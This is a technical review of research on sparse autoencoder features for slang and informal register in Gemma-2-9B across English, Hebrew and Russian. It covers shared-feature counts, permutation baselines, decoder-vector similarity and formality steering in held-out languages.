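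Another test could hold the meaning constant and change the word. Sun and colleagues provide 836 slang sentences with definitions and plain paraphrases. In one paraphrase, *excellent* replaces *blazing* as the description of a jacket. Both versions express approval, so approval cannot explain a difference in a feature's activation between them. The change in vocabulary could, but a feature that passes both this test and the same-word test would be hard to explain by either vocabulary or approval.

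Paraphrases of whole sentences would extend the test beyond slang. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, collected about 110,000 pairs by asking people to rewrite informal sentences from a question-and-answer site. One pair is "Gotta see both sides of the story" and "You have to consider both sides of the story", which are equally emotional. But one of the rewrites that Pavlick and Tetreault collected turned "Lexus cars are awesome!" into "Lexus brand cars are very nice", which is more formal but less enthusiastic. A study that uses such pairs would have to measure sentiment and keep only the pairs where it stays the same.

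The closest multilingual template is the training data from *mStyleDistance* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It contains pairs of near-paraphrases, written by GPT-4 and meant to differ in only one trait, with 100 pairs per trait in each of nine languages. Formal tone, sentiment words, metaphor and politeness are separate traits, so researchers could check whether a supposed register feature responds only to the first of these four. The languages include Russian but not Hebrew. The pairs are also imperfect, since human annotators saw more of the trait in the intended sentence only 79% of the time.

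Differences in content can easily outweigh differences in register unless researchers control for content. Qiu and colleagues tested whether models place a sentence closer to one with the same style and different content, or to one with the same content and a different style. For formality, an ordinary multilingual model placed the sentence closer to the one with the same style only 16% of the time. Their own model, which they trained to ignore content, did so 71% of the time.

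### Slang is a small part of informal register

When people make a sentence more formal, they mostly change things other than slang. Pavlick and Tetreault recorded the kinds of changes made in 100 formal rewrites of informal sentences. Half of the rewrites corrected capitalisation, 39% corrected punctuation, 16% expanded contractions such as *don't*, and only 8% replaced slang or idioms. The sentences came from website posts, so the figures for capitalisation and punctuation would mean little for speech. But contractions, dropped words and fillers such as *well* also make speech casual, and none of these is a slang word with a literal equivalent.

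Informality may not come from any single word. *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015) gives the example "For all the stars in the sky, I do not care," which is informal as a whole even though its words are formal. A method that reads only one target word per sentence cannot be used to look for features of this kind.

Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and informal register are different, and that changes of register often affect the grammar of a whole sentence. They argue that their steering experiments link the two, since adding the features found on slang words lowers the formality of whole completions. This is good evidence that the features do more than recognise slang words, but it is less clear that they act on register alone. Most of the 20 English prompts invite an opinion, such as "The presentation was" or "The coffee from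 that shop tastes". Adding a direction for enthusiasm would turn "satisfactory" into "amazing", which a judge of formality would probably score lower. Also scoring the same completions for sentiment would show how much of the change in formality remains when enthusiasm stays constant.

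## Counting the features that languages share

*A Universal Vibe?* counts shared features by scoring every SAE feature separately in English, Hebrew and Russian. Kialy and colleagues run each sentence through Gemma-2-9B-IT, take the residual stream at the target term, and encode it with an SAE that has 131,072 features. A feature's score in a language is how often it is active on slang uses minus how often it is active on literal ones:

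$$\Delta_i = \frac{\text{slang uses on which feature } i \text{ is active}}{\text{all slang uses}} - \frac{\text{literal uses on which feature } i \text{ is active}}{\text{all literal uses}}$$

The score ignores how strongly the feature is active. Feature 35440 at layer 20 has these scores:

| | Active on slang uses | Active on literal uses | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9% | 7.8% | 52.1 |
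| Hebrew | 24.0% | 2.8% | 21.3 |
| Russian | 28.7% | 1.3% | 27.4 |

The researchers calculate scores before rounding, so the Hebrew row is off by 0.1. In each language, they rank all features by score and keep the top 100. The features on all three lists are the shared core. Feature 35440 is one of them, ranking first in English, second in Hebrew and fifth in Russian.

Its score is about twice as high in English as in the other two languages, which would fit an English-anchored hub. Feature 93521, also in the core, instead scores 39.7 points in English, 13.0 in Hebrew and 42.0 in Russian. Both features score lowest in Hebrew. Mislabeled examples can explain only a little of the low Hebrew scores, because if 13% of the Hebrew "slang" were literal, the scores would shrink by only about 13%.

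The SAEs come from a public collection that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer of the base 9B model, but only for layers 9, 20 and 31 of the version tuned to follow instructions. Kialy and colleagues used layers 9 and 20 and left out layer 31 because very few features there were active often enough on the target terms.

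### A small core and a long tail

Most features are on only one language's list:

| Number of lists the feature is on | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three (the shared core) | 9 | 10 |
| Two | 32 | 30 |
| One | 209 | 210 |
| Distinct features in all | 250 | 250 |

The core is therefore about 4% of the distinct features, but it is a larger part of any single list. At layer 20, 10 of the 100 features most associated with English slang are also on the Hebrew and Russian lists. The core includes some of the highest-scoring features, such as features 35440 and 93521, which are both among the top five in every language at layer 20.

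Feature 115163 at layer 20 is on two lists and behaves quite differently from the features in the core. It has the highest score in Hebrew and the third highest in Russian. In Russian it is active on 46.5% of slang uses and 9.0% of literal ones. It separates the two less cleanly in Hebrew, where it is active on 51.6% of slang uses and 29.6% of literal ones. It does not track slang in English, yet the words its direction makes more likely are English, such as *stuff*, *crazy* and *gonna*.

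More features appear in the Hebrew and Russian lists but not the English one than in the Hebrew and English lists but not the Russian one. Kialy and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model was trained on less text in Hebrew and Russian than in English. The choice of words could also explain it, since slang uses of words for "fire" and "bomb" make up a large part of both the Hebrew and the Russian data.

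Some of the 210 features on only one language's list are not strictly language-specific. A feature ranked 90th in Russian and 110th in English counts as Russian only, although it tracks slang in both. The tiers also don't show differences in strength within the core. Feature 106322 at layer 9 scores 32.9 in Russian but averages 17.5 across the three languages, so its English and Hebrew scores average only about 10.

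### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose someone drew three lists of 100 features at random from the whole SAE. The expected number of features on all three would be

$$131{,}072 \times \left(\frac{100}{131{,}072}\right)^3 \approx 0.00006$$

That standard, by which even one shared feature would be remarkable, is too easy to beat because most features are rarely or never active on these words and have no realistic chance of reaching a list. Features that are often active also have noisier scores. In the Russian data, a feature that is active on half of all instances, whatever their meaning, would typically score about 2.8 points above or below zero by chance, compared with about 0.2 points for a feature active on one instance in a thousand. Lists based on pure noise would therefore tend to contain the same often-active features in every language.

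Kialy and colleagues accounted for this with a permutation test. They randomly shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language, recalculated every score, made new top-100 lists and counted the features on all three. Shuffling leaves each feature's activity unchanged and breaks only its connection to the labels. In 10,000 repetitions, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. The real cores have 9 and 10 features, more than any shuffle produced, so this kind of chance is a very poor explanation for them.

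An average of 0.74 is over 12,000 times the figure for random draws from the whole SAE. It is what one would expect from drawing the lists out of about 1,160 equally likely features:

$$\frac{100^3}{1{,}160^2} \approx 0.74$$

Under the same rough model, chance could account for most of the features on exactly two lists. Two random lists from such a pool would share $100^2/1{,}160 \approx 8.6$ features, or about 7.9 after leaving out those also on the third list. That makes about 24 over the three pairs of languages, compared with observed totals of 32 and 30. (The expected number would be lower if some features were more likely than others to reach a list.) The permutation test covers only the features on all three lists, so it is not evidence for the ones on two.

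### When a few words supply most of the data

Many of the instances are uses of the same few words, especially in Hebrew and Russian, so they are not independent evidence. The test shuffles them individually, as if they were.

This matters most when some words are mostly slang and others mostly literal. In the earlier example, one word had 90 slang and 10 literal uses and another had the reverse, so a feature that only detected the first word would score 80 points. Shuffling all 200 labels lowers its score to around zero, which makes the 80 points look far above chance.

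Shuffling labels only within each word would expose the problem, because the first word would still have 90 slang labels after every shuffle and the feature would score 80 points every time. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes this as exchange within blocks, where a block is a set of observations that depend on one another in the same way. It also describes treating each block as a single unit, which here could mean calculating the difference between slang and literal use for each word, then reversing its sign for randomly chosen words. This would test whether a feature's score is consistent across words, and no word could dominate the result just by being common.

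*Multi-level block permutation* finds that stricter shuffling controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, but it reduces statistical power somewhat, which makes real effects harder to detect. This loss would matter far more for Russian and Hebrew, which have fewer than 20 target terms each, than for English.

According to the published rates, feature 93521 is active on only 1.0% of literal uses in English and Russian and 0.3% in Hebrew. A feature that only detected a word would be active on that word's literal uses too. Feature 93521 must also respond to several slang words in both Russian and English. It is active on 43.0% of the Russian slang, but the three most common words make up only 36.4% of that slang, so at least four words must contribute. By the same calculation, at least twelve words must contribute to the 40.7% of English slang on which it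 is active.

The Hebrew data don't support that conclusion. Feature 93521 is active on 13.3% of the Hebrew slang, but the word for "fire" alone makes up 26.6% of that slang. If a feature were active on just half the slang uses of that one word, that would account for all of 93521's rate and most of feature 35440's 24.0%. Until the researchers publish rates for each word, the evidence is therefore stronger for the overlap between English and Russian than for any overlap with Hebrew.

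### No single slang feature

A model might have one feature that is active on slang and inactive otherwise. To look for such a feature, Kialy and colleagues used each feature on its own as a classifier over all three languages, labelling an instance as slang whenever the feature was active. They then calculated each feature's precision and recall.

Feature 93521 comes closest on precision, at 0.966. It is almost never active on a literal use, but its recall is 0.240, so it misses about three quarters of the slang. Other features have high recall but low precision. Feature 26379, also at layer 20, is active on more than 85% of the slang but also on a lot of literal text. High recall means little without precision, since a feature that was always active would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of slang in the data.

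SAE features commonly have low recall, whatever the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new text resembling the examples on which a feature was active, then checked whether the feature was also active on the new text. Many features that seemed easy to interpret were often inactive on the new text, even though human raters confirmed that it resembled the original examples. On average, features were less reliable in larger SAEs across seven types of SAE.

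One cause is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S but inactive on *short*. A feature specific to *short* activates instead, and its direction also encodes that the word starts with S. Training encourages this because it favors fewer active features. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives a more general example, in which a feature for mammals becomes a feature for mammals other than pigs.

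Slang has the same structure, since calling a film *fire* is one way of being casual. If an SAE has a feature for *fire* as praise, a more general feature for casual speech may not activate on those uses. No one has tested the features of the shared core for absorption, which would make the core look smaller than it is. A general feature could lose most of its Hebrew score because more specific features cover the few common Hebrew words, and then drop off the Hebrew list.

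Although this SAE has no single slang feature, the model could still have a single direction for informality that the SAE divides among many features. Testing this requires comparing the features' directions as well as counting them.

### How firm the number is

The layer 9 core contains the same nine features in both versions of *A Universal Vibe?*. At layer 20, the first version lists nine features and the revised version lists ten, but only feature 35440 appears in both lists.

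The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs of two sizes for this layer, with 16,384 and 131,072 features. Apart from 35440, the first list has eight features, all with numbers below 16,384. Only one in eight features in the larger SAE has a number that low, so the chance of drawing eight of them at random is about 1 in 17 million.

The scores also suggest that the first list was wrong. It gave feature 3249 an average score of 42.6 points, but the highest scores for any feature in the larger SAE were 52.1 in English, 22.0 in Hebrew and 42.0 in Russian, so no feature could average more than 38.7. The first list also left out feature 93521, which ranked among the top four in every language in another table in the same version. The new list therefore looks like a correction, so the change is little evidence that the core itself is unstable.

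If eight features did come from the smaller SAE by mistake, the best shared feature there would have an average score of 42.6, compared with 33.6 for feature 35440, the best in the larger SAE. That would fit a pattern Lieberum and colleagues describe, called feature splitting, in which one feature in a small SAE often seems to correspond to several more specialised ones in a larger SAE. A feature for casual speech in general could split into one for each language, or one for each kind of casual speech. Counting shared features in SAEs of several sizes would show how much the 4% depends on SAE size.

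The treatment of rare features also matters. Kialy and colleagues use a filter that keeps only features active on at least 5% of slang uses and at least ten times overall. They apply it when they pool the languages, as in the classifier test, but not when they rank features for the top-100 lists. The counts fit this description, since the lists at layer 20 contain 250 distinct features and only 169 passed the filter in the first version.

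Filtering before ranking would have produced a very different baseline. Three random lists of 100 drawn from only 169 features would share about 35, so a core of ten would not be evidence of sharing. Filtering after ranking would shorten the lists by removing features whose scores are based on a few instances. Either order is defensible if the permutation test follows the same one. The first version compared its shuffles with an overlap of 20 features but listed only nine, which shows how easily the steps can become inconsistent.

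The length of the lists is a choice as well. The published top-ten lists allow a check with a much stricter cut-off:

| | Features on all three top-ten lists | Distinct features | Core as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 | 2 (38266 and 58884) | 25 | 8% |
| Layer 20 | 2 (35440 and 93521) | 23 | 9% |

The core makes up about twice as large a share of the distinct features with lists of ten as with lists of 100. Longer lists would add more shared features, but chance overlap grows with the cube of the length. In the rough model with 1,160 candidates, three random lists of ten would share 0.0007 features, lists of 100 would share 0.74, and lists of 200 would share about 6. There is no natural cut-off, so "about 4%" describes the core at only one list length. The finding that some features rank very high in all three languages is more robust.

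### Features for casual English only

Some features for style seem to belong to one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) looks for language-specific features in Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model about a ninth the size of Gemma-2-9B, using ordinary text in 15 languages without labels for register. Its method, SAE-LAPE, calculates how often each feature is active in each language, then measures how evenly that activity is spread across the languages.

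The count includes only features that are active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature belongs to every language in which it is active at least half as often as in the language where it is most active. If only one language meets that condition, the feature is language-specific. Of about two million features across the model's 16 layers, 540 were language-specific and 503 belonged to several languages. Most language-specific features were in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle ones.

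Two of the English features, both in the last layer, seem to concern register. Feature 67343 is active on conversation and storytelling, including idioms, hesitations and filler words. Feature 5889 is active on numbers, dates, conjunctions and lists in formal or factual writing. Together they support the idea that a model can represent casual and formal style separately in its dominant language.

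The evidence that these features represent register is weaker than the evidence for the shared core. Andrylie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe each language-specific feature from the 40 examples that activated the feature most. A model using these descriptions to predict where a feature would be active was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. No one compared casual and formal uses of the same words.

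The English-only label is also uncertain. The texts in the other languages are translations from English, and a translator may remove the *uh*s and false starts of a transcribed conversation. A feature for hesitant speech would then be less active in Turkish or Korean even if it worked equally well in those languages. Andrylie and colleagues note that English dominates the model's training data, which may give the model more finely divided features for English. A feature they call "specific" to one language can also be active in another, as with a Japanese feature that is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

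The two studies also define sharing so differently that the same feature could count as shared in one and English-only in the other. Feature 35440, the highest-scoring feature in Gemma's shared core, is active on 59.9% of slang uses in English, 24.0% in Hebrew and 28.7% in Russian. The Hebrew and Russian rates are both less than half the English rate, so the SAE-LAPE rule, if applied to slang uses, would classify it as an English feature. The same rule would assign feature 93521 to English and Russian but not to Hebrew.

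## How the shared features are arranged and how they change with depth

If the model had one direction for informality and the SAE divided it among many features, those features should have similar decoder vectors. Kialy and colleagues test the shared core for this with what they call an island score:

$$\text{island score} = \frac{\text{mean cosine between pairs of core features}}{\text{mean absolute cosine between core features and random features}}$$

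The random features come from the same SAE as the core.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the core | 9 | 10 |
| Pairs of features | 36 | 45 |
| Mean cosine within the core | 0.065 | 0.152 |
| Mean absolute cosine with random features | 0.0150 | 0.0195 |
| Island score | 4.3 | 7.8 |

The first version of *A Universal Vibe?* reported 6.0 for layer 20, based on a largely different list of features. Both versions conclude that the shared representation becomes more coherent with depth, although the revised one calls this a descriptive trend rather than a strong claim about how the model works.

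### How similar the features are

A cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, and 0.065 to about 86 degrees. Unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart, so even at layer 20 the core features point in very different directions.

Small similarities still add up when the features are averaged, which is how Kialy and colleagues make their steering direction. Lieberum and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder vector at 1. The length of an average of $n$ such vectors therefore depends only on $n$ and their mean cosine $\bar{c}$:

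$$\lVert \bar{d} \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{c}}$$

The average of ten identical unit vectors has length 1, and the average of ten unrelated ones has length 0.316. For the ten core features at layer 20, the length is $\sqrt{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.152} = 0.487$, 54% more than for unrelated vectors. For the nine features at layer 9, it is 0.411, only 23% more than for nine unrelated vectors.

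Averaging the decoder vectors increases the share of the result that comes from what they have in common. Suppose each unit-length decoder vector at layer 20 is the sum of a part common to all ten and a part unrelated to the others. A mean cosine of 0.152 then implies a common part of length $\sqrt{0.152} = 0.39$ and a separate part of length 0.92. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged, while the separate parts mostly cancel and shrink to 0.29. The common part therefore rises from 15% of the squared length of a single vector to 64% of the squared length of the average. At layer 9, the same calculation gives a rise from 6.5% to 38%.

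The average is therefore a better candidate for a general direction of informality than any single feature, and more so at layer 20 than at layer 9. The calculation doesn't show what the common part represents, which could be casual speech, strong feeling or a tendency to produce English words.

The same mean could also come from an uneven arrangement. If five of the ten features had cosines of about 0.68 with one another and the other five were unrelated to everything, the mean over all 45 pairs would again be 0.152. This is plausible because only about half of the core features make recognisably casual words more likely, and the words that the rest make more likely have no clear pattern. A full table of the 45 cosines would show whether the core is one loose group or a tight group with some unrelated features attached.

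### Problems with the score

The island score divides the average of signed cosines by the average of their absolute values. Positive and negative cosines can cancel only in the numerator, so a random set of features would score near 0 rather than 1. Random features have a mean cosine with one another of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20, which would give them island scores of roughly 0.05 and 0.07.

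This mismatch does not inflate the result. With absolute values in both places, a random set would score about 1 and the core would score at least as high as it does now. With signed values in both places, the denominator would be so close to zero that the ratio would be meaningless. But a score of 7.8 is harder to interpret than the plain mean cosine, and the denominator changes with depth. The mean cosine within the core is 2.3 times as high at layer 20 as at layer 9, while the island score is only 1.8 times as high, because core features at layer 20 also have larger cosines with random features.

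The choice of comparison group matters more. Most random features have nothing to do with slang, and any set of features on one theme might be closer together than random ones. So the core features could resemble one another because they all respond to slang, whether or not three languages share them.

A fairer comparison would use features that track slang equally well but appear on only one language's list. If ten English-only features also had a mean cosine of about 0.15, the island score would reflect clustering among slang features in general, and sharing between languages would not help explain it. If their mean cosine were much lower, the core features would be more tightly clustered than slang features found on only one list.

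The same lists would allow a comparison between languages. If the Hebrew-only features were about as close to the Russian-only features as to one another, the languages would share a direction that extends well beyond the core, and counting identical features would have understated the sharing. Under an English-anchored hub, both sets should be closer to the English-only features than to each other. Google DeepMind has published the decoder vectors, so anyone with the complete lists of 100 features could make these comparisons without running the model.

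### Changes between the two layers

The core is almost the same size at both layers, so the number of shared features gives no sign that sharing increases with depth.

Kialy and colleagues also report that 892 features pass their activity filter at layer 9 and only 169 at layer 20. They take this to mean that the model represents informal register with fewer features at the deeper layer. However, the filter only requires a feature to be active often enough on slang uses, so a feature that is active on every noun would pass, even though it is just as active on literal uses. These figures are counts of the features that are often active on these words, and most of those features may have nothing to do with register.

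They also depend on which SAE the researchers chose. Lieberum and colleagues released several for each layer, which differ in how many features are active on a typical token. More features would tend to pass the filter in an SAE with more active features.

Comparing slang and literal uses within one layer avoids that problem, since both go through the same SAE. Slang uses activate more features than literal uses at layer 9 but fewer at layer 20, where their total activation is also lower. This could mean that the model has a compact representation of slang by layer 20. It could also mean that the SAE has fewer features for slang senses and reconstructs their vectors less accurately. Researchers could check the second explanation by comparing the SAE's reconstruction errors on slang and literal uses.

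The scores of individual features do not improve with depth. These are the scores, in percentage points, of the features on all three top-ten lists:

| Feature | Layer | English | Hebrew | Russian | Lowest score as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38266 | 9 | 34.3 | 21.7 | 41.5 | 52% |
| 58884 | 9 | 36.7 | 18.5 | 41.1 | 45% |
| 35440 | 20 | 52.1 | 21.3 | 27.4 | 41% |
| 93521 | 20 | 39.7 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 31% |

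The layer 9 features track slang more evenly across the languages, but the layer 20 features are active less often on literal uses in Hebrew and Russian (at most 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% to 11.7% at layer 9). Over the whole core, the average score falls from 21.1 points at layer 9 to 17.2 at layer 20, so by this measure the shared features distinguish slang from literal use slightly better at the shallower layer.

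### Why the two cores have no feature in common

No feature number appears in both cores. This is expected whatever the model does, because Google DeepMind trained a separate SAE for each layer and the features in each are numbered arbitrarily. For example, feature 35440 at layer 9 has no special connection with feature 35440 at layer 20.

Researchers can instead match features by their directions, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matches each feature to the feature in the previous layer with the most similar decoder vector. It links these matches into chains because features change too much to be matched directly between distant layers. The paper also tests the matches on Gemma-2-2B by removing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one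 becomes inactive. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five closest, at least for matches within the residual stream.

Eleven such steps would connect layer 20 to layer 9. If the chains from the layer 20 core ended at the layer 9 core, the model would be carrying one shared representation forward and adjusting it. If they ended elsewhere or broke off, the model would be building a new one. Each step could introduce errors, and *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) finds that match quality also depends on how many features are active in the SAEs, so the chains would need the same removal test.

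### Steering is stronger at layer 9

The revised version of *A Universal Vibe?* finds that steering is weaker at layer 20, whereas the first version reported that it was stronger there. The calculation with averages suggests that steering should work better at layer 20, because the core's average has a larger common part there, and the first version made this argument.

Kialy and colleagues multiply the steering direction by a coefficient and correlate that coefficient with the formality of the resulting text. A more negative correlation means that formality falls more consistently as the push towards casual language grows. Besides the core, they tested features that rank in the top 20 for two languages but not for the third, and used them to steer the third:

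| Direction added | Language steered | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | English | −0.623 | −0.506 |
| Shared core | Hebrew | −0.637 | −0.398 |
| Shared core | Russian | −0.631 | −0.505 |
| Features from the other two languages | English | −0.701 | −0.724 |
| Features from the other two languages | Hebrew | −0.675 | −0.768 |
| Features from the other two languages | Russian | −0.628 | −0.770 |

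In every language, the shared core controls formality more strongly at layer 9, while the two-language sets do so more strongly at layer 20, so neither layer is better overall. The "sharpening" with depth describes how the core features are arranged, not how well they control the output. Kialy and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the revised version.

The comparison between layers is also weakened because the residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth, so the same coefficient makes a smaller relative change at a later layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found growth of about 4.5% per layer in an older model, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured about 7.7% per layer in Gemma-2-2B. At those rates, the vector would be 1.6 to 2.3 times as long at layer 20 as at layer 9, and a coefficient of 100 at layer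 20 would make the same relative change as a coefficient of about 44 to 62 at layer 9.

Vector length may grow at a different rate in Gemma-2-9B, but this growth could explain part of layer 9's advantage with the shared core. It cannot explain why the two-language sets work better at layer 20. A fair test would set the coefficient as a fraction of the vector's typical length at each layer. It would also report how far formality falls, because a correlation measures the consistency of the change, not its size.

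### Why arrangement and control can differ

A feature that detects something in a text does not necessarily make the model write it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in two ways. The input score is high if the words that activate a feature match the words its direction promotes. The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes those promoted words more likely in the model's output. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and near-zero output scores, while in the last third the pattern reversed.

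Kialy and colleagues choose their core features by how well they detect slang, so those features may not be the best ones for producing it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports the same problem across several steering methods and tasks, where the features with the highest statistical scores are not the most effective set for steering.

An example from Arad and colleagues suggests how a feature that detects something in the input could still change the output. When they strongly amplified a layer 8 feature that is active on the word *primary*, the model repeated *school*, as if continuing from "primary". Adding the core direction at layer 9 might similarly make the remaining layers treat the text so far as slangy and continue in the same style. No one has tested this explanation for informal register.

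The arrangement of features has some connection with how easily they steer a model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with one feature at a time and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of the 9B model, features whose decoder vectors had closer neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.546 over 73 features. The proposed reason is that adding a multiple $\alpha$ of one direction also adds about $\alpha c$ along any neighbour at cosine $c$, which helps if the neighbour promotes the same behaviour.

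The correlation was weaker at layer 36, at −0.327, and 46% of the features there never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues compared features within a layer by how close each was to any other features in the SAE. Their result gives a reason to expect that a closely grouped set of slang features would steer more easily than a scattered set at the same layer, but it doesn't predict which of two layers would be better for steering.

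### Two layers out of 42

Kialy and colleagues call layer 9 a middle layer and layer 20 a deep one. Lieberum and colleagues number the model's 42 layers from zero, so layer 9 is the 10th layer and layer 20 is the 21st, exactly halfway through the model. The comparison is therefore between a layer in the first quarter of the model and one at its middle, with none from the second half.

Measurements at two layers also cannot show how the similarity of the shared features changes across the whole model. It might rise steadily to the end, level off after layer 20, or peak at layer 14 and already be falling by layer 20. Layer 31, which Kialy and colleagues left out because it failed their activity filter, would have provided a third point. That layer may still have usable information about register, because a layer where many specialised features each cover a few slang words could fail a filter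 that requires each feature to be active on 5% of slang uses. Features at layer 31 can also steer the model. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues obtained a higher score with unselected features at layer 31 of the same model than at layer 20 (0.387 against 0.293).

The researchers say they chose layers for which trained SAEs were available. But Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs for the base model, which cover every layer, work almost as well on the instruction-tuned model, so the researchers could have studied every layer. The same would be possible on newer models with Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

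A sweep would need a new permutation baseline for the core at every layer, SAEs with similar numbers of active features, and steering coefficients scaled to the length of the residual stream. The three hypotheses would then predict different profiles:

| Measured at every layer | Separate memorisation | Language-neutral concept | English-anchored hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared core | Close to the shuffled baseline throughout | Above the baseline in the middle, falling towards the end | Above the baseline in the middle, falling towards the end |
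| Similarity of slang directions in different languages | No higher than for unrelated features | Rises in the middle by about the same amount for every pair | Rises most for pairs that include English |
| Steering one language with a direction from another | Little effect at any layer | Works about equally well between any two languages where their directions align | English directions affect Hebrew and Russian more than those two affect each other |

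The fall towards the end is predicted from the general pattern that middle layers share more than late ones. If the features for informal register instead became steadily more similar up to the last layers, the "sharpening" would be a real trend with depth. The size of the core would not distinguish a neutral concept from an English hub, because both would produce the same curve. The direction and steering measures could distinguish them if researchers calculated these measures for each pair of languages instead of averaging over all three.

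## Steering formality and transfer to held-out languages

To test whether the shared core influences what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues added it to the residual stream during generation. They average the decoder vectors of the $n$ core features and divide the average by its own length, which gives a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar d}{\lVert \bar d \rVert}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

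They then add a multiple of this direction after the chosen layer $L$, at every token $t$ that the model generates:

$$h'_{L,t} = h_{L,t} + \alpha v$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ should make the text more casual and a negative one more formal. The six strengths used were −150, −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100.

Because $v$ has length 1, $\alpha$ is the length of the whole change. The change along each of the ten core features is smaller, averaging $\alpha$ times the length of $\bar d$. That length is 0.487 at layer 20, so a strength of 100 adds about 49 along each core feature on average.

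This method is cruder than setting one SAE feature to a chosen value because it adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the core features are already active there. Negative strengths have no direct counterpart in SAE feature activations, which never fall below zero. Subtracting the core might therefore produce text without slang, but there is no strong reason to expect official language.

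The model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages. In English, 15 of the openings are neutral, such as "The exam results were", and five are casual, such as "Dude, the game last night was". Native speakers translated the openings into Hebrew, Russian and German, and a language model translated them into the other five languages. With six steering strengths, that makes about 1,080 completions. GPT-4o-mini scored each one from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

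### How far the scores move

In the six held-out languages, the average formality score falls from 0.548 at a steering strength of −150 to 0.245 at 100. The first version of the study reported a larger fall, from 0.628 to 0.231. Most of the fall is on the informal side, and even the strongest steering towards formal language leaves the average close to the middle of the scale. This is consistent with a steering direction built from features that detect slang, since a sentence without slang is usually ordinary rather than formal.

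At layer 20, the correlation between steering strength and score is −0.506 in English, −0.505 in Russian and −0.398 in Hebrew, over 120 completions in each language. A correlation of −0.5 means that a straight-line fit on steering strength accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the scores. The rest comes from differences between the openings, errors by the judge and any curve in the relationship. The casual openings probably weaken the correlation, because a sentence that begins with "Dude" can't become much less formal.

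Scores can still differ clearly between the two ends of the range when only a quarter of the variance is explained. If the relationship were linear with normally distributed scatter, a completion at 100 would score lower than one at −150 about 89% of the time in English and about 82% in Hebrew.

The first version steered with a largely different list of layer 20 features and reported larger correlations. These are its figures for all nine languages:

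| Language | Role | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | −0.703 | 49% |
| Hebrew | Source | −0.737 | 54% |
| Russian | Source | −0.732 | 54% |
| German | Held out | −0.689 | 47% |
| Japanese | Held out | −0.753 | 57% |
| Hindi | Held out | −0.546 | 30% |
| Thai | Held out | −0.592 | 35% |
| Georgian | Held out | −0.353 | 12% |
| Amharic | Held out | −0.368 | 14% |

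The source-language correlations shrank by 0.20 to 0.34 in the revised version, so the held-out figures in this table probably overstate the effect of the corrected core. The order of the held-out figures may also be unreliable, because Hebrew went from the strongest of the three source languages to the weakest.

Being related to a source language does not explain the differences in correlation. Japanese has the strongest correlation even though it is unrelated to any source language, while Amharic, a Semitic language like Hebrew, has one of the weakest. Georgian and Amharic probably had the least training text of the six languages, so the model may write them less well. GPT-4o-mini may also score them less accurately, and the correlation alone cannot separate these two possible causes.

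Japanese may do well partly because its grammar makes formality easy to see. A speaker chooses a plain or polite verb form in almost every sentence, and a judge can tell which from the ending. Counting these endings would be a useful test of whether a direction found from English, Hebrew and Russian slang also moves Japanese verbs from polite to plain forms. Because those verb forms weren't used to find the direction, such a shift would be better evidence that it represents register than a few more slang words would be.

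### Random directions

To check that the judge wasn't mistaking garbled text for casual text, Kialy and colleagues steered English and German with randomly chosen features, using strengths of −150, 0 and 150. In the first version, five sets of 20 random features had average correlations of 0.018 in English and 0.002 in German, compared with −0.495 and −0.821 for the core. The revised version uses sets of ten random features, the same size as its core.

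The completions steered with random features also received ordinary formality scores of about 0.4 to 0.5. So the judge doesn't rate every disturbed completion as informal, and steering by this amount in an arbitrary direction doesn't make text casual.

A wider range of steering strengths should produce a stronger correlation if the effect is steady. In German the correlation strengthened from −0.689 in the main test to −0.821, but in English it weakened from −0.703 to −0.495. The most likely reason is that a strength of 150 is too much for English and no longer lowers the score reliably. Kialy and colleagues capped the main test at 100 because the text starts to deteriorate above that strength.

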